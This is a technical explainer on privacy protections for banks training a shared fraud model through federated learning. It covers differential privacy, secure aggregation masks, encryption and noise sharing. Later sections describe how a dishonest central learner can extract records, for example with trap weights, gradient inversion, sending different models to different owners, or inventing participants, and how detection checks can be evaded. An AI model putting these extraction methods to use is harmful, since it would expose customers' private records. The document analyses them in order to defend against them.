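At the central level, the owners usually send exact updates, and the learner adds noise before it publishes the model. If the learner is honest, this protects the records from anyone who sees only the published model, but not from the learner, which has already read the exact updates. Lowy and Razaviyayn point out that a central guarantee may rely entirely on the server to add the randomness, so it does not imply an inter-silo guarantee. Inter-silo privacy, however, implies central privacy with the same budget.

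An honest-but-curious learner that adds exactly the agreed noise follows the protocol, but it still receives the exact gradients and can run any calculation that works on them, such as working out a bank's fraud rate from its first reply. So if an owner trusts the learner only to compute correctly, a privacy budget means little to that owner until it knows who adds the noise.

### One record, one customer or one bank

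When the noise protects only single records, how well it hides a bank's overall fraud rate depends on how the learner behaves. In a logistic regression for fraud, with features scaled so that no record's gradient is larger than 2, the noise on each entry has a standard deviation of about 0.019 for 30,000 records, 100 rounds and a privacy budget of 1. An honest learner that starts with all parameters at zero can estimate the bank's fraud rate from the first reply to within about 1.9 percentage points, which is useless if the true rate is 1 per cent. A dishonest learner could send all-zero parameters in all 100 rounds and average the replies, which would narrow the margin to about 0.19 points without weakening the protection for any single record.

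An owner that wants to hide facts like this has to protect more than single records. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), which describes a framework for banks and hospitals, protects the whole institution. This works against the learner only if the institution adds the noise itself, and it has to add a lot. If all of a bank's records can change, its average gradient can move by 2Ξ instead of 2Ξ/n. For 100 rounds and a privacy budget of 1, the noise scale is then 200Ξ, while the true reply is at most Ξ.

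A trusted learner could instead add the noise to the average across all owners, which would reduce the noise scale to 200Ξ/N. That is 67Ξ for three banks, which is still far too much, but only 0.02Ξ for 10,000 phones. Protecting an owner's whole dataset therefore suits phones, where each owner is one person. Lowy and Razaviyayn consider it a poor fit for banks and hospitals, whose data come from many people.

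Protection for one customer lies between these two. It has to cover all of a customer's payments, or a household's whole year of meter readings. A customer may also have accounts at several banks, so the same person can appear in a different record at each one, even under Wu and colleagues' assumption that no two owners hold the same record.

Under their rule, if up to κ owners may hold the same record, each must use a budget of ε/κ, just as two banks sharing a record each halve theirs. Each owner's noise becomes κ times larger, and since the error limit depends on 1/ε², the error can be up to κ² times larger, or four times for two banks.

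*Cross-Silo De-Anonymization Under Local Differential Privacy* (Liu and Li, 2026) extends the idea from records to people. Its definition compares two situations that differ in all of one person's records at all the owners. If a customer has ten payments at one bank, four at a second and one at a third, and each record has a budget of 1, the customer's total budget is 15. To reduce that total to 1, the banks would have to cut the budget per record to 1/15, which could make the error 225 times larger.

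Adding up budgets gives a worst case, so Liu and Li also ask when an attacker could identify someone. In their model, each owner gives one yes-or-no answer about the target and sometimes flips it at random. The attacker needs answers from a number of owners proportional to log(n)/ε², where n is now the population size. For a million people and ε = 1, their formula gives a threshold of roughly 125 owners. This suggests that an attacker is unlikely to identify someone from one noisy answer from each of three banks, but the formula does not cover a hundred rounds of detailed gradients.

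Liu and Li also show that two owners' answers can together reveal a sensitive attribute even if neither answer reveals it alone. For example, one owner might hold a random bit, and the other the same bit flipped whenever the customer has the attribute. Comparing the two bits reveals the attribute, and moderate noise makes the comparison less reliable without preventing it.

In their yes-or-no model, owners that choose their noise independently cannot prevent identification once there are enough of them, so they have to coordinate. For banks, this would mean agreeing on how many of them may hold data on the same person. Wu and colleagues call finding the actual overlap without exposing customers an open problem. If three banks cannot find the overlap, they have to assume that any customer may be at all three. Even with only one record per customer at each bank, they must divide every privacy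 budget by three and accept an error up to nine times larger.

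## Showing the learner only the total

If every bank adds enough noise to protect its own records, the combined gradient contains every bank's noise. The learner needs only the total of the replies, so the banks can also use secure aggregation to hide the separate replies from it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a version that Google researchers designed for training across phones.

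### Masks that cancel

Suppose three banks hold the values 12, 30 and 7 and do their arithmetic modulo 100. Before the round, each pair of banks agrees on a random mask: 45 for banks 1 and 2, 81 for banks 1 and 3, and 20 for banks 2 and 3. In each pair, the lower-numbered bank adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it from its own.

| Bank | Value | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | + 45 + 81 | 138, which becomes 38 |
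| 2 | 30 | − 45 + 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | − 81 − 20 | −94, which becomes 6 |

The learner adds 38, 5 and 6 and gets 49, the true total, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. It learns nothing more from the separate messages. Values of 20, 20 and 9 with masks of 45, 73 and 30 would have produced the same three messages, and any other values with a total of 49 would fit those messages equally well.

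Real updates are long lists of decimals, some of them negative. Each bank multiplies its average gradient by its number of records, rounds the results to whole numbers on an agreed scale, and adds the modulus to any negative number, so −2 becomes 98 when the modulus is 100. The modulus has to be large enough that the true total never wraps around.

A mask for a million parameters is a million numbers long, so each pair of banks agrees only on a short seed, which both expand into the same mask with a pseudorandom generator. To agree on the seed, every bank keeps a secret key and publishes a number computed from it. Each bank in a pair combines its own key with the other's public number, and both get the same seed. The learner passes the public numbers along but cannot feasibly work out the seed from them. Unlike the masks in the small example, these masks protect the banks only against a learner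 with realistic computing power.

Protection adds a modest amount of traffic. Bonawitz and colleagues report that 1,024 phones, each with an update of about a million 16-bit values, send 1.73 times as much data as they would without it. Most of the increase comes from the larger modulus, since a sum of 1,024 such values needs 26 bits, compared with 18 for a sum over three banks.

### When a bank drops out

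If bank 3 goes offline before it sends its message, the learner has only 38 and 5. These add up to 43, but banks 1 and 2 hold 42 in total. The extra 1 comes from the masks 81 and 20, which bank 3 would have subtracted and which add up to 101, or 1 modulo 100.

The learner could ask banks 1 and 2 for those masks, but if one of them went offline before answering, the learner would have to make another repair, and so on. Bonawitz and colleagues avoid this by having each bank split its secret key into shares beforehand and give them to the other banks. Any t shares restore the key, and t − 1 shares reveal nothing about it. For t = 2, the secret can be the height of a straight line at zero, and the shares are other points on the line. A secret of 20 and a slope of 7 give shares of 27, 34 and 41. Two shares determine the line, but one share doesn't narrow down the secret, because a line can be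 drawn through that share and any possible secret. The real scheme does this arithmetic modulo a large prime. With enough shares of bank 3's key, the learner can recompute the leftover masks and correct 43 to 42.

But bank 3 may only have been slow, and if its message of 6 arrives after the repair, the learner can add back 81 and 20 and read the value 7. To prevent this, each bank also adds a mask of its own, say 50 for bank 3, and gives out shares of that mask too. Bank 3 now sends 56 instead of 6. The learner may ask for shares of a bank's key if the bank has dropped out, or for shares of its own mask if its message is included in the total, but never for both. If the 56 arrives late, adding back 81 and 20 gives the learner only 57, which could correspond to any value because the learner doesn't know bank 3's own mask.

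The learner therefore has to report the same dropouts to everyone. Suppose there are five banks and two shares are enough to reconstruct a secret. A learner could tell banks 1 and 2 that bank 3 has dropped out, and tell banks 4 and 5 that it is still there. The learner would then collect two shares of bank 3's key and two shares of bank 3's own mask, and could read bank 3's value. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) notes that the protection assumes a server that is "honest and consistent" about dropouts.

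An honest-but-curious learner meets this condition, so the basic protocol does not check it. Privacy then depends on the learner's honesty, unlike when each bank clipped its gradients and added its own noise. A stronger version by Bonawitz and colleagues adds a round in which the owners sign the list of survivors and check one another's signatures.

The threshold t has to be larger than the number of owners who might collude with the learner, but no larger than the number who will still be online at the end. TU Berlin's *Handling User Dropouts* gives typical dropout rates of 5 to 30 per cent for phones. With 100 phones, 20 colluders and 20 dropouts, any threshold from 21 to 80 works. With three banks, one colluder and one dropout, only t = 2 works. After the dropout, the learner gets a total for only two banks, and if one of them is the colluder, the learner can work out the other's value.

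Banks could do without the repair. *FederBoost* (2020) assumes that large organisations will not drop out, which makes its protocol much simpler. If a bank drops out, the banks can cancel the round and restart with fresh masks once every bank is back.

Researchers at JPMorgan have reduced the number of exchanges instead. In *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024), each owner communicates only once per total, which also makes dropouts easier to handle. Flower's *Secure aggregation, one shot* reports that the bank's research group has contributed such a module to Flower's open-source federated learning software. This is not evidence that rival banks use the module to train together.

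### Encryption, and who holds the key

Homomorphic encryption is another way to compute the same total. In a simplified example, each bank encodes its value as a power of 2, so multiplying the encoded values adds the original ones. Multiplying 2¹², 2³⁰ and 2⁷, for instance, gives 2⁴⁹. Some real schemes work much like this, but they use randomness and a key so that nobody without the key can read the exponents.

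How well this protects a bank depends on who can decrypt its updates. In the shared-key scheme of Saengtong and colleagues, one owner or an outside party generates the key for everyone. Any bank that intercepted another's encrypted update could read it, so the scheme also needs secure connections.

Yıldırım and colleagues split the decryption key among the banks, so a bank can protect its update by refusing to help decrypt it, but one absent bank prevents all the others from reading the model. A threshold scheme, in which any t shares are enough to decrypt, tolerates absences but lets t colluding shareholders read any encrypted update they obtain. *Mario*, by Nguyen, Lepoint and Trieu, gives the shares to several servers instead of the owners, so owners can join or leave between rounds.

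The banks could also split the values themselves between two servers. Bank 1 splits 12 into 70 and 42, bank 2 splits 30 into 55 and 75, and bank 3 splits 7 into 90 and 17, all modulo 100. One server adds 70, 55 and 90 to get 15, the other adds 42, 75 and 17 to get 34, and the two results add up to the total, 49. Each server sees only random numbers, so the banks need no keys, but they need two operators that will not collude.

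These routes also differ in who sees the total. With cancelling masks, the learner sees the total as soon as it adds up the messages. With encryption, the owners can decrypt the total themselves and keep it from the learner.

### What the total still reveals

If bank 3 colludes with the learner, they can subtract its 7 from 49 and find that banks 1 and 2 hold a combined 42. If bank 2 joins them, they also learn bank 1's 12. In a round with only two banks, either bank can expose the other by colluding with the learner.

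None of this is a flaw in the protocol. Bonawitz and colleagues prove that the learner and fewer than t colluding owners learn nothing beyond their own inputs and the sum of the other owners' inputs. When only one other owner is left, the sum is that owner's input, so Nguyen and colleagues assume that at least two owners stay honest.

The learner needs all 999 other phones to collude with it to isolate one phone's contribution among 1,000, unless it can invent participants. With three banks, it needs two colluders, or just one if the learner is itself one of the banks, as it often is.

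A large group also hides more because nobody knows much about its members. In an example from Bonawitz and colleagues, the developer of a keyboard app learns that someone in a random group of users typed a certain word, but not who. Learning that one of three named banks has a fraud problem reveals much more.

The total reveals even more when the banks differ in size. Suppose one bank has 270,000 payments and two others have 15,000 each, and the learner works out from the total that 5,700 of the 300,000 payments were fraudulent. If it knows only that the small banks' combined fraud rate is at most 3 per cent, it can infer that they account for no more than 900 of these. The large bank must therefore have between 4,800 and 5,700 fraudulent payments, a rate of 1.8 to 2.1 per cent.

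The total may expose a single record. If the learner again starts the fraud detector at a = 0 and b = −2, and the €840 payment is the only fraudulent one at any of the three banks, the summed gradients are −840 for a and −1 for b. The learner can no longer tell which bank handled the payment, but it still has the amount. The banks also need to add noise to protect the record.

### Sharing out the noise

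One bank could add all the noise to the total, but it could then tell the learner what the noise was, and if it dropped out, the total would have no noise. Balle, Bell and colleagues (2019) reject this solution for both reasons in *Differentially Private Summation with Multi-Message Shuffling*.

Each of N banks can add independent noise with 1/N of the variance that a single trusted curator would use. The variances of independent noise add up, so the noise in the total has the same variance as the curator's. If the noise is normal, its distribution also matches exactly, because a sum of independent normal variables is normal. Laplace noise does not split into smaller Laplace variables, but Balle and colleagues use a whole-number version that can be split exactly in another way. Each party adds the difference between two draws from a Pólya distribution, which is a distribution over counts.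 Whole-number noise also suits the masks, which already use arithmetic modulo a whole number.

In the earlier count of fraud victims among the three banks' 90,000 customers, with a privacy budget of 1, a trusted learner's noise had a standard deviation of 1.4. Full noise at every bank raised that to 2.4. Shared noise brings it back to 1.4 without a trusted learner. Each bank adds noise with a standard deviation of only 0.8, so the masks must keep the learner from reading the separate messages. If the learner could read them, only a third of the intended noise variance would protect each bank's count, or a hundredth with 100 owners.

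Collusion weakens the guarantee even if the masks work, because colluders can subtract their own noise from the total along with their values. With three banks, one colluder leaves two thirds of the noise variance and two leave one third. Under the usual formula for normal noise, the privacy budget is inversely proportional to the standard deviation, so a budget of 0.5 becomes about 0.61 with one colluder and 0.87 with two.

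To correct for this, each bank can plan for c colluders and add 1/(N − c) of the curator's variance instead of 1/N. The honest banks' noise is then enough by itself, but if nobody colludes, the total has N/(N − c) times the variance needed.

| Colluding banks out of three | Variance left without the correction | Each bank's corrected share | Standard deviation of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 1/3 | 1.4 |
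| 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1/3 | All | 2.4 |

To guard against two colluders, each bank has to add the full amount of noise, so sharing the noise gains nothing. Sharing helps much more in large groups. With 100 owners of whom half might collude, allowing for the colluders raises the standard deviation of the total noise by a factor of 1.4, whereas having every owner add the full amount would raise it by a factor of 10. Owners who drop out don't contribute their noise, so the banks have to allow for them in the same way.

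Three banks can thus reduce the noise by a factor of at most 1.7, and only if they trust one another not to collude. They may do better to each add full noise and also use masks, because each bank's records then keep their privacy guarantee even if everyone else colludes. The masks also hide each bank's own fraud rate from an outside learner, which noise designed to protect single records does not do reliably.

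Another way to stop colluders is to keep the noise hidden from everyone. *Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026) reviews 22 systems that combine cryptography with noise. In some of them, several servers jointly generate the noise in encrypted form, so no colluder knows any part of it to subtract. These systems need only as much noise as a trusted curator would add, but the computation is slower.

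### The price of a sum without cryptography

The definition of (t, ε)-differential privacy limits how much one party's input can change what a coalition of up to t others sees. Masks and encryption cannot meet it literally, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could break them. Beimel and colleagues therefore add a computational version. Let A be any practical algorithm that examines the coalition's view and outputs 0 or 1. For every coalition T of up to t parties, and any inputs x and x′ that differ only in the entry of one party outside T,

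P[A(View_T(x)) = 1] ≤ e^ε · P[A(View_T(x′)) = 1] + a negligible amount

A differentially private function meets this definition if the parties compute it with a protocol that is secure against t curious parties. Here x and x′ differ in one party's whole input, but banks that want to protect single records would let them differ in just one record.

Beimel and colleagues also prove how much accuracy the parties lose without cryptography. In their basic setting, n parties each hold a 0 or a 1 and communicate only with a curious curator, who wants the sum. If ε is at most 1 and the protocol has ℓ rounds (two or more), then with at least some fixed probability the curator's answer is wrong by at least

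c√n / (ε · ℓ · √(log ℓ))

where c is a constant. With few rounds, the error is therefore of order √n.

The proof compares a situation where every party holds a 0 with one where each party holds a 1 with a small probability, chosen so that roughly √n/ε parties hold a 1 when there are few rounds. Because every party protects its own bit, each answer shifts the odds between the two situations by a fraction of only about 1/√n. The shifts go in both directions and partly cancel, so even with n of them the curator cannot reliably tell the two situations apart, although their sums differ by about √n/ε.

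A simple protocol comes close to this limit. At ε = 1, each party reports its true bit with probability 2/3 and the opposite bit otherwise, and the curator corrects the count for the expected number of false reports. With 10,000 parties, the corrected count has a standard deviation of about 141, compared with 1.4 for a trusted curator.

Letting the parties talk to one another does not help unless they send many messages. The same bound on the error holds for any protocol with a fixed pattern of communication and at most n(t + 1)/4 messages, which is about 12.5 million for 10,000 parties and coalitions of up to 5,000. With so few messages, at least half the parties communicate with no more than t others. Those others might all be in the coalition, so each of these parties has to hide its bit from all of them, as it would from a curious curator.

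With threshold encryption and shared noise, the number of messages only has to grow in proportion to n, and the error falls to around (log n)/ε. Beimel and colleagues use normally distributed noise and make each party's share large enough that enough noise remains even if half the parties subtract theirs.

These bounds matter far more for millions of phones than for three banks, since √3 is only about 1.7 and the constant c is unspecified. Capano and colleagues mention a Google system in which each user's device added its own noise. The system failed to detect a signal common to a million users, despite billions of reports. Google now combines masks with noise to train word prediction for its phone keyboard, and Apple combines secure aggregation with differential privacy to learn which scenes people often photograph.

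### Accuracy and running costs

Yıldırım and colleagues compare two training methods. The first trains under encryption and adds noise only to the finished model. In the second, every owner adds noise in every round. They used handwriting samples from 100 people, five of whom took part in each of 500 rounds. A lower test loss means a more accurate model, and a lower estimated ε means better privacy.

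| Noise setting | Method | Test loss | Estimated ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Noise in every round | 1.00 | 9.13 |
| Lower | Encryption, noise at the end | 0.86 | 6.02 |
| Higher | Noise in every round | 2.37 | 7.26 |
| Higher | Encryption, noise at the end | 1.09 | 4.32 |

Encryption improved accuracy because training continued from an exact model. It also improved the estimated privacy, because colluding owners saw only a noisy average over five owners instead of the last owner's noisy update. The noise was √5 times as large relative to one owner's contribution. This privacy advantage depends on the server not colluding with those owners.

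The researchers also tested a version in which the owners could inspect a noisy copy of the model during training. At the lower noise setting, inspecting it in every round raised the estimated ε from 6.02 to 8.43, which removed most of the privacy gain.

Yıldırım and colleagues estimated these values of ε from how well a simulated attacker could tell which of two datasets an owner had used. The values are not guarantees, because a better attack could give higher ones. They left out the first 100 rounds because their attack gave unreliable estimates there. The experiment protected individuals, each with their own small dataset, rather than single records at a bank.

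The study does not measure how much encryption slows training either. The estimates needed 4,000 training runs, too many to do under encryption, so the researchers used unencrypted data. They separately simulated the numerical errors that encryption would cause and found little effect on accuracy once the model had begun to learn. But they cite an earlier system that would need up to a week to train one small image network under encryption.

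Capano and colleagues compare encrypted training with federated learning. In encrypted training, the owners send encrypted data to servers that do all the training, which can take 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. Clipping alone can account for half the running time, because comparisons and square roots are slow on encrypted numbers. Federated learning is about ten times faster, since the owners compute and clip their gradients on unencrypted data and the servers only have to add. Communication then takes up most of the running time, up to 95 per cent. However, the owners see the combined model after every round, whereas encrypted training can hide it from everyone until the end. For strongly convex losses, hiding the intermediate models can also allow a tighter privacy guarantee for the same noise.

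Simpler models take much less time to train. In PEA, one of the systems in the review, the owners first extract useful features from their own data, and the servers then train only a logistic regression on the encrypted features. On a standard set of small images, this was 100 times faster than the alternative and as accurate as an image network. Banks that already use logistic regression on payment tables would start with a similarly small model.

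## What survives if the learner breaks the rules, and how compliance can be checked

A learner that follows the rules can usually infer little about a single record from an average over many, because the other records obscure its contribution. But a learner that cheats can choose the model's parameters so that most of the other records contribute nothing to the average.

### Parameters chosen to expose records

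In the first layer of many neural networks, a neuron responds to a record only if the weighted sum of the record's features, plus a bias, is above zero. As described earlier, the learner can recover a record exactly if it is the only one in the batch that triggers a particular neuron. With ordinary parameters, this exposes only some of the records in a large batch. Boenisch and colleagues exposed more of them with what they call trap weights, where half of a neuron's weights are negative and the other half are positive but slightly smaller in magnitude.

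Suppose a neuron has weights of −1, −1, 0.9 and 0.9 and a bias of zero, and all features lie between 0 and 1. A typical record such as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) gives −0.1, which doesn't trigger the neuron. The record (0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.8) gives 1.23, which does. If a layer has a thousand such neurons, with the positive weights in different places, many records will each trigger a neuron that no other record triggers.

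In 2021 this method perfectly recovered more than half of the photographs in batches of 100 from ImageNet, a standard image collection. It also recovered more than 65 per cent of the film reviews in batches of the same size. The learner needed only a small sample of similar data to set the weights.

Later attacks recover more records. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* adds a subtraction step. If one neuron responds only to record 1 and another responds to records 1 and 2, the learner recovers record 1 from the first neuron, then subtracts its contribution from the second to get record 2. The attack also tunes the biases so that these chains of subtractions run longer. It recovered 98 per cent of the photographs in batches of 300. After tuning on one batch of similar data, it recovered every row in batches of 512 from a table of phone sensor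 readings.

These methods work best when the first layer takes in the raw data, which is unusual for image networks. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this restriction without changing the network's design. It recovers the values that reach a later layer, then works backwards to the image, using the fact that natural images compress well. For ImageNet batches of 256, its squared error was roughly 400 times smaller than that of the best earlier attack in the comparison. The main tests used networks with only four layers, so the result may not carry over to larger models.

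A learner that only wants to know whether an owner holds a specific record has an easier task. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Accurate Membership Inference by a Dishonest Central Server in Federated Learning*, set the model's parameters so that a small group of neurons responds only to values extremely close to the target record's. Training changes those neurons only if the record is in the data. In the main tests, with up to 8,192 images per owner, the learner got the right answer every time from a single reply. The few errors in exploratory tests all came from duplicate or nearly identical images in the public datasets.

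A dishonest learner could try the same method on a model trained only on accounts reported for suspected money laundering. Holding thousands of other records would not protect a bank, because those records leave the chosen neurons unchanged.

### Getting around secure aggregation

*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that a learner can get a single owner's update without breaking any cryptography, by sending different models to different owners. Suppose the three banks would normally send updates of 12, 30 and 7, which total 49. The learner sends the proper model to bank 1, but sends banks 2 and 3 a model whose neurons never activate. Banks 2 and 3 then send updates of zero, so the total is bank 1's update, 12.

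The attack works with any number of owners, even if a trusted outsider computes the sum. Proofs for secure aggregation assume that a dishonest party cannot tamper with the honest parties' inputs. In training, those inputs are updates that depend on the parameters the learner sends, so a dishonest learner can influence them.

Banks 2 and 3 could easily notice that their updates were all zeros, so Pasquini and colleagues also describe a version that manipulates only a few parameters, perhaps two among millions. The target's gradient for those parameters is nonzero only if its data have a property the learner is looking for, and the other owners' gradients for them are always zero. Gong and colleagues sent each of ten owners a model with a different set of image filters switched on, so that each owner's gradients appeared in a different part of the total. They could then reconstruct images from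 totals that covered 640 images.

A learner can also defeat both secure aggregation and shared noise by inventing participants. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) considers a learner that fills a round with participants it controls and one real target. The invented participants send zeros and add no noise, so the total is the target's update with only the target's share of the noise. In a round of 100 participants, that share has a hundredth of the intended variance. The learner then uses trap weights to extract records from the update.

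This is a realistic threat for phones, whose owners cannot see who else takes part. For a research project, Google researchers added 189 of their own devices to the live training of the company's phone keyboard. Banks can require a fixed list of named participants and check one another's digital signatures, so the learner would have to forge a bank's signature or persuade a real bank to collude.

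### Which protections survive

The table compares six forms of protection. An obedient learner is honest-but-curious. The learner in the middle column also follows the protocol, but pools its information with some of the owners.

| Protection | Obedient learner | Obedient learner colluding with owners | Malicious learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain updates | Reads every update | Reads every update | Can also make updates expose chosen records |
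| Secure aggregation proved for an obedient learner | Sees only the total | Sees the honest owners' total | Can read single updates |
| Secure aggregation proved for a malicious learner | Sees only the total | Sees the honest owners' total | Cannot remove the masks, but can make the total expose one owner |
| Shared noise under secure aggregation | Full privacy guarantee for records | Weaker guarantee, unless the owners planned for the collusion | Perhaps only one owner's share of the noise |
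| Each owner's own noise | Full privacy guarantee for records | Full guarantee | Full guarantee, if owners clip and count replies |
| Noise added by the learner | Reads exact updates, but protects the published model | Can pass exact updates to the colluders | May add no noise at all |

**Plain updates** give no formal protection in any column. Colluding owners give the learner their own records and updates, which help it interpret the rest. A malicious learner can use trap weights to create favourable conditions for an attack instead of waiting for them to occur.

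**Secure aggregation proved for an obedient learner** hides individual updates as long as the learner follows the rules and at least two owners do not collude with it. A malicious learner can unmask an owner's update by telling different owners different things about who has dropped out. It can also replace the public keys that owners exchange through it with its own, so that each owner unknowingly agrees its masks with the learner.

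**Secure aggregation proved for a malicious learner** uses signatures to stop both tricks. The first two entries are the same as before. In the last column, the masks hold, but if the learner has silenced every bank except one, the sum reveals that bank's update. The proof doesn't rule this out because it covers only how the parties add their updates, and the attack happens earlier, when the learner chooses the models.

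If each owner adds a share of the noise, the intended privacy guarantee holds as long as the learner follows the protocol and every owner contributes. Colluding owners can weaken it by subtracting their own shares, and a malicious learner that invents participants can leave the target protected only by its own share. Sending owners different models does less damage here, because owners whose gradients are forced to zero still add their noise.

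**Each owner's own noise** keeps its guarantee in all three columns, because the mathematics holds for any parameters the learner might send. The guarantee may be weak, however. Gong and colleagues could partly reconstruct images at a privacy budget of 10, which is consistent with the theory because that budget is a very loose limit. Smaller budgets made the trained model much less accurate.

When **the learner adds the noise**, it sees the exact updates. If it colludes with some owners, it can give them those updates or tell them what noise it added. A malicious learner can publish the model without any noise.

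### Whether owners can spot tampering

A bank that noticed a suspicious model could refuse to reply. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2023) examined the main existing attacks by malicious learners and concluded that owners could detect all of them. One type, for example, has to pass an image unchanged through a network's early layers, which in one common network requires overwriting 98 per cent of the weights.

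Garov and colleagues propose a ratio for detecting attacks that make one record dominate the average. In each layer, the owner divides the size of the largest single-record gradient by the sum of the sizes of the others. Gradients of size 9, 1, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 3. In the earlier €840 payment example, every other record's gradient was zero, so the ratio would be infinite. The ratio measures how exposed a record is regardless of the learner's motive, so a bank can also use it with an obedient learner. However, if a bank refuses to reply only when one record stands out, its refusal reveals that it has such a record.

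Garov and colleagues then built an attack, SEER, to evade these checks. They train the shared model together with a secret decoder, which picks out an image by a particular property, such as being the darkest in the batch. SEER can extract an image from a batch of up to 512 images, and the ratio looks normal because only the decoder separates that image from the others.

Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, reply that such attacks cannot be both highly effective and hard to detect in realistic systems. SEER relies on the model rescaling its internal values with statistics from the current batch, and on owners taking only one training step before they reply. Many federated systems meet neither condition. Wang and Li also found a weakness in Garov and colleagues' ratio, which stayed near zero during a crude earlier attack that exposes many records at once.

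The most thorough test so far supports the view that owners can detect tampering. In *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) tested checks against four newer attacks, including SEER. The checks look for improbable patterns in the weights and compare the new model's losses and gradients with those of the owner's previous model. The checks detected the manipulated models in every run of all 22 set-ups.

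In two of the set-ups with ten owners, the checks wrongly flagged 34 and 24 per cent of honest rounds. With more cautious thresholds, they wrongly flagged only about 4 per cent in each and still caught nearly all the attacks. A bank would still get about eight false alarms in 200 rounds. If the learner cheated only once in those rounds and was caught, about eight of the bank's nine alarms would be false.

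The attacks in this test were also not designed to evade these checks, and all the data were images. *ARES* came out later, but it gives the neurons in one layer identical weights, which is the kind of pattern these checks are meant to detect. A fraud model with 21 parameters has much less to inspect, and starting it at b = −2 would not look suspicious.

Model checks also cannot catch a learner that has not altered the model. The subtraction method in *Cascading Gradient Inversion* recovered about 95 per cent of the photographs in batches of 128 from a network with ordinary random parameters. It works only if a wide first layer takes in the raw data and each owner takes a single training step. Its success fell to 18 per cent with batches of 256, so a bank that averages over 30,000 payments has much less to fear from it, although it recovers unusual records first.

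### When cheating pays

Detection can deter a covert learner, one that would cheat if it could get away with it. Aumann and Lindell define security against covert parties using a deterrence factor, d. If a party cheats successfully with probability p, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least d × p. Cheating here means achieving something that would be impossible if a trusted outsider did the computation.

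The protocol itself has to detect cheating, and it must almost never accuse an honest party. Otherwise, as Aumann and Lindell point out, a real cheat could blame a fault in the protocol. Model checks with a 4 per cent false-alarm rate do not meet this requirement. They can give a bank a reason to refuse a round, but they are weak evidence in a contract dispute.

In Aumann and Lindell's two-party protocol, one party prepares several encrypted copies of the agreed program. The other party picks one copy at random, opens and inspects all the others, and then uses the one it picked. If one of two copies is rigged, inspection finds it half the time, which gives a deterrence factor of 1/2. With ten copies, the factor is 9/10. In the simplest version, a factor of 1/2 needs only twice the work of a protocol for honest-but-curious parties.

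Suppose cheating is worth G to the learner if nobody notices, and getting caught costs it P. If a cheat who is caught gains nothing, the expected profit is

(1 − d) · G − d · P

This is positive only if G is more than d/(1 − d) times P. If the cheat keeps what it took even when caught, the expected profit is G − d · P, which is positive at a lower threshold, when G is more than d times P.

| Chance of getting caught | Cheating pays if a caught cheat gains nothing | Cheating pays if a caught cheat keeps the gain |
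|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Gain is more than the penalty | Gain is more than half the penalty |
| 9/10 | Gain is more than 9 times the penalty | Gain is more than 0.9 times the penalty |

If a set of customer records is worth €5 million to the learner and the contractual penalty for cheating is €1 million, a detection probability of 1/2 would not deter the learner. A probability of 9/10 would, but only if the learner got nothing when caught. Of the three versions of Aumann and Lindell's definition, only the strictest guarantees this.

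The timing of a check therefore matters. A bank that inspects the model before replying can withhold its update if the learner fails the inspection, but if auditors find the manipulation a month later, the learner already has the data. Auditing a random half of the rounds has about a 1/2 chance of detecting a single act of cheating. A learner that cheats in ten rounds would escape detection only about once in a thousand times, but many attacks need only one round.

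Aumann and Lindell believe that covert behaviour describes business, finance and politics better than honest-but-curious behaviour does. They argue that companies may be willing to cheat, but not to risk the embarrassment, bad press and damage to their reputation if someone finds out. This seems more plausible than assuming that every company follows the rules even when nobody can check, but they don't support it with data on how companies behave.

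Reputation matters most to a learner that needs the banks' future business, such as a software company that runs many joint projects, and less to one that is about to leave the market or to a central bank that the banks cannot replace. A contract can set a penalty for breaking the rules, but a company can lose no more than it owns, and the other parties must be able to prove the breach. A supervisor can inspect logs that the banks never see, but if the supervisor is itself the learner, somebody else has to supervise it.

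None of these deters a learner that follows the protocol from studying the updates, since doing so leaves no trace in the protocol and may not break any rule. Penalties on a company may also fail to deter individual employees. Boenisch and colleagues note that often only two or three people need to approve a change to a company's code, so a small group could arrange an attack. An intruder who takes over the learner's computers has no reputation with the banks to lose.

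Covert security also has the gap that Hazay and Lindell found in the definition for malicious parties. Aumann and Lindell prove that any protocol secure against malicious parties is also secure against covert ones, including the protocol in which one bank sends another its flag on an account. A proof of covert security therefore does not guarantee that such flags stay hidden.

### What technical checks prove

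**Comparing models.** Before they reply, the banks can compare short fingerprints of the parameters they received. Models that differ even slightly have different fingerprints, so the learner can no longer suppress the updates from banks 2 and 3 while bank 1 trains normally. A colluding bank could lie about its fingerprint, but if at least two banks are honest, they can confirm that they have the same model. The total will then include at least two updates from that model.

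Phones cannot easily compare the models they receive in this way. In *RLSA-PFL*, Sultan, Bo and colleagues (2025) have intermediate servers make the comparison, and suggest that companies such as Amazon or Microsoft could run them. Their check works if at least one of these servers and two owners are honest. They also list four earlier masking schemes that are secure against malicious parties, only one of which detects unequal models.

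Matching fingerprints prove only that everyone received the same model. That model could still be harmful, because the learner could send the same trap weights to all three banks.

**Verifying the total.** The banks can rule this out by calculating each new model themselves. They know the previous parameters, the step size and how many records each bank holds, so they need only the correct total of the updates. Pasquini and colleagues point out that verifying the total is pointless if the learner alone updates the model, because it could report the right total and then send out any parameters.

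Three banks can verify the total most simply by each sending its masked update to the other two as well as to the learner. In the earlier example the masked updates were 38, 5 and 6, so every bank could work out the total of 49. If the learner announced 59, all of them would notice. Large groups need a method that requires less communication, such as a check value that the learner cannot forge.

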